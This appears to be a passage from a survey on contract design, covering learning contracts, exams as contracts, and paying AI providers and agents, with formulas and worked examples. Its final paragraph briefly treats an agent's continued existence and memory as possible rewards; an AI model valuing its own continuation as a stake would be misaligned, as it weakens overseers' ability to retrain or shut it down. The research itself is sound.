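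Linear contracts are easier to learn because setting the share slightly too high loses the principal little. In that example, the best share is 1/2, which leaves her 3. At 0.51 the agent still takes action 3 and she keeps 2.94, but at 0.49 he switches to action 2 and she keeps only 2.04. The principal can therefore test K evenly spaced shares, one of which lies just above the best share and loses her at most 1/K per round, or S/K over S rounds. A standard algorithm for finding the best of K options adds a regret of about √(KS). The two losses balance at K = S^(1/3), which gives a regret of about S^(2/3).

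With general contracts, paying slightly more can greatly reduce the principal's gain. Under the optimal contract (0, 0, 3), adding 0.01 to the payment for outcome 2 makes the agent switch to action 2, and the principal's gain falls from 3.5 to about 2.5. Zhu and colleagues found that her loss stays small if she moves all the payments slightly towards the corresponding rewards. Going 1 per cent of the way, to (0, 0.01, 3.04), keeps the agent on action 3 and reduces her gain by only 0.035. But the safe directions form a narrow cone around this one, and the number of cones needed to cover all possible contracts grows exponentially with m.

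### When learning is easier

The lower bound holds even if the principal meets the same agent every time, but the proof gives that agent exponentially many actions. Francesco Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti therefore studied a single agent with few actions. Their regret is of order mⁿ · S^(4/5), times a polynomial in n and m. Yurong Chen and colleagues instead assumed that costlier actions make high outcomes more likely and that effort has diminishing returns. Their regret bound is of order m^(11/21) · S^(20/21) for any number of actions. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) also considers identical agents with diminishing returns, and gives a method that needs only polynomially many samples.

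With ten outcomes and three actions, the first of these bounds improves on the trivial bound of one unit per round only after at least 10¹⁵ rounds, and the second only after about 10¹¹. For agents whose types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) achieves a regret of order S^(3/4), times a polynomial in n and m, under an additional assumption.

Better feedback reduces regret far more. If the principal meets the same agent in each of S rounds and observes her own exact expected utility instead of a random outcome, the regret of learning a linear contract falls to order log log S, and log log S is below 3 for a million rounds.

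Dütting, Feldman, Ponitka and Soumalias studied another kind of feedback in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025). Their principal has a sample of past agents whose types she knows in full, so she can calculate how each would have responded to any contract. The number of agents she needs to find a nearly optimal contract for the whole population depends on the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a class of contracts is. It is the largest number of agents for which one can set a target payoff for each and find, for every subset, a contract that meets the targets for exactly the agents in that subset. A more flexible class needs more data because it is easier to overfit.

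A polynomial number of samples is enough if payments are capped. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) uses this result to derive a regret of about √(mS), with m outcomes and S rounds, for a principal who learns each agent's type after committing to a contract. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, that is about 3,200 instead of at least 316,000. So general contracts are hard to learn mainly because the principal learns little from a single outcome.

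Without a cap, no finite sample is enough once there are three outcomes and two actions. But Chen and colleagues showed that for any cap, there are problems in which the best capped contract is worse than the best uncapped one by an arbitrarily large factor. Linear contracts avoid this dilemma. According to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026), the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of actions or outcomes, and it grows at the same rate as the number needed to estimate the payoff of one fixed contract. The principal can pick the share that would have done best on the sample.

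In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues call it an appealing open problem whether the monotone likelihood ratio property makes general contracts learnable from outcomes alone. The property implies one of Chen's two conditions, that costlier actions make high outcomes more likely. The open question is whether it can also replace the other condition, diminishing returns.

### Exams as contracts

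People also adapt to algorithms that assess them. The number of books in an applicant's home predicts academic success, but a university that used it for admissions would encourage applicants to buy books without reading them. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) modelled the choice between such gaming and real improvement. In their model, a student divides one unit of effort among several actions, such as studying and cheating, to get the highest grade. Effort xᵢ on action i raises feature j, such as a homework or exam score, by xᵢqᵢⱼ. The teacher sees only the features and computes the grade by multiplying each feature j by a weight tⱼ and adding the results.

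Alon, Magdalen Dobson, Ariel Procaccia, Talgam-Cohen and Jamie Tucker-Foltz showed that this is formally a contract problem. The features are the outcomes, the weights are the payments, and every action has zero cost because the student has a fixed budget of effort to use. If an action's qᵢⱼ sum to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to an extra outcome with zero payment.

Suppose a course has homework and an exam. A student who puts all their effort into cheating scores 0.8 on the homework and 0 on the exam, while one who studies scores 0.5 and 0.4. If homework counts for three quarters of the grade, cheating earns 0.6 and studying earns 0.475. If it counts for half, cheating earns 0.4 and studying earns 0.45. Studying earns the higher grade whenever the weight on homework is below 4/7.

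Suppose the student can also cram, which gives 0.6 on the homework and 0.5 on the exam. Five sixths of a unit of cramming produces at least as much of both features as a full unit of studying, so no choice of weights will make the student study, and the teacher needs a different exam. In general, some weights induce an action exactly when no combination of actions produces at least as much of every feature with less total effort. This is the counterpart of Hermalin and Katz's condition for contracts.

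Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for one student, a weighted sum can induce any effort that another grading rule rewarding higher scores can, even if effort has diminishing returns. This no longer holds when different students face the same rule. Alon and colleagues give an example with n students in which a more complex rule induces all of them to study, while a weighted sum can induce only one to do so.

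### Paying for AI work

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen say that moral hazard arises whenever someone delegates a task, whether to a human or to an AI agent. They expect AI agents to have huge sets of possible actions and outcomes, and all parties to use machine learning. They also suggest that programmed agents may show a "hyper-rationality" that is harder to expect of people. In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues are more cautious and list shifting assumptions about rationality and commitment among the new challenges. They suggest paying a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement instead of the usual charge per token.

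Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Talgam-Cohen examined a problem with token prices in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024), which is that a provider can secretly answer with a cheaper model and charge the same. Suppose the better model costs 3 cents per answer and passes an automatic quality check 90 per cent of the time, while the cheaper one costs 1 cent and passes 60 per cent of the time. If the provider is paid p cents for each answer that passes, the better model is at least as profitable when 0.9p − 3 ≥ 0.6p − 1, so p must be at least about 6.7 cents.

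But the user usually doesn't know the provider's costs, so Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen designed contracts that work for a range of costs. In the example, a payment of 10 cents would be enough for any cost difference up to 3 cents. They proved that the best such contracts correspond to statistical tests that distinguish the desired model from all cheaper alternatives at once. On language-model benchmarks, these contracts performed only marginally worse than contracts based on known costs.

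Checking quality also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) combines payment for performance with a plan for how much information about quality to buy. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the agent choose both a model and a token budget, and derived the best linear contract. In their theory, the agent switches to another model when the share the principal offers reaches a threshold. They calibrated the theory with pairs of open-weight models on the MATH and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. Simple learning algorithms playing principal and agent came close to the predicted equilibrium. The experiment supports the theory for a profit-seeking business that chooses between models, but it does not test whether a language model itself responds to pay.

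Dima Ivanov and colleagues, including Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, studied agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At each step of a task, the principal offers a contract for the next outcome. Their method alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and improving the contracts. They proved that it converges to an equilibrium in which neither party wants to deviate at any step. They used neural networks to apply it to randomly generated games and to a game in which several agents collect coins. The agents respond to payments because the payments are part of the reward they are trained to maximise.

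An agent that is still learning may not respond optimally to each contract, and the principal can exploit this. Guru Guruganesh and colleagues (2024) studied an agent who favours actions that have paid well in the past. If a project can only succeed or fail, the principal's best plan is to pay a fixed share for a while and then pay nothing. The agent keeps working for some time after the payments stop.

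### Do language models respond to pay?

The basic model fits a company that sells access to a language model fairly well, since the company bears the computing costs and wants money. It less clearly fits the language model itself. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) write in *Teaming Up with AI* that how AI agents respond to incentives depends on training and fine-tuning. They see this as an opportunity, because developers can program or train an agent's objective. But a principal who can set the objective directly has less need for a contract, so contracts matter more when someone else has trained the agent.

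Early experiments also give limited support to the idea that AI agents' rationality is unusual. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that AI agents could predict which tasks would need more resources but did not necessarily make the best use of those predictions. In their tests, a project kept more of its quality when a conventional algorithm divided the budget using an AI agent's estimates than when an AI agent divided the budget itself.

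*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues, a moral hazard game in which some language models chose contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and deliberating more brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium. This suggests that best response reasonably approximates the behaviour of some models in some settings. However, the effort and payments were part of a game, so the result may be better evidence of how well the models reason about incentives than of whether pay would change their work on a real task.

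A contract gives an AI agent an incentive only if its terms can affect what the agent does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when the terms change, instead of assuming that it responds. It also treats an agent's memory, reputation and continued existence as possible rewards, which the one-off model with monetary payments leaves out.
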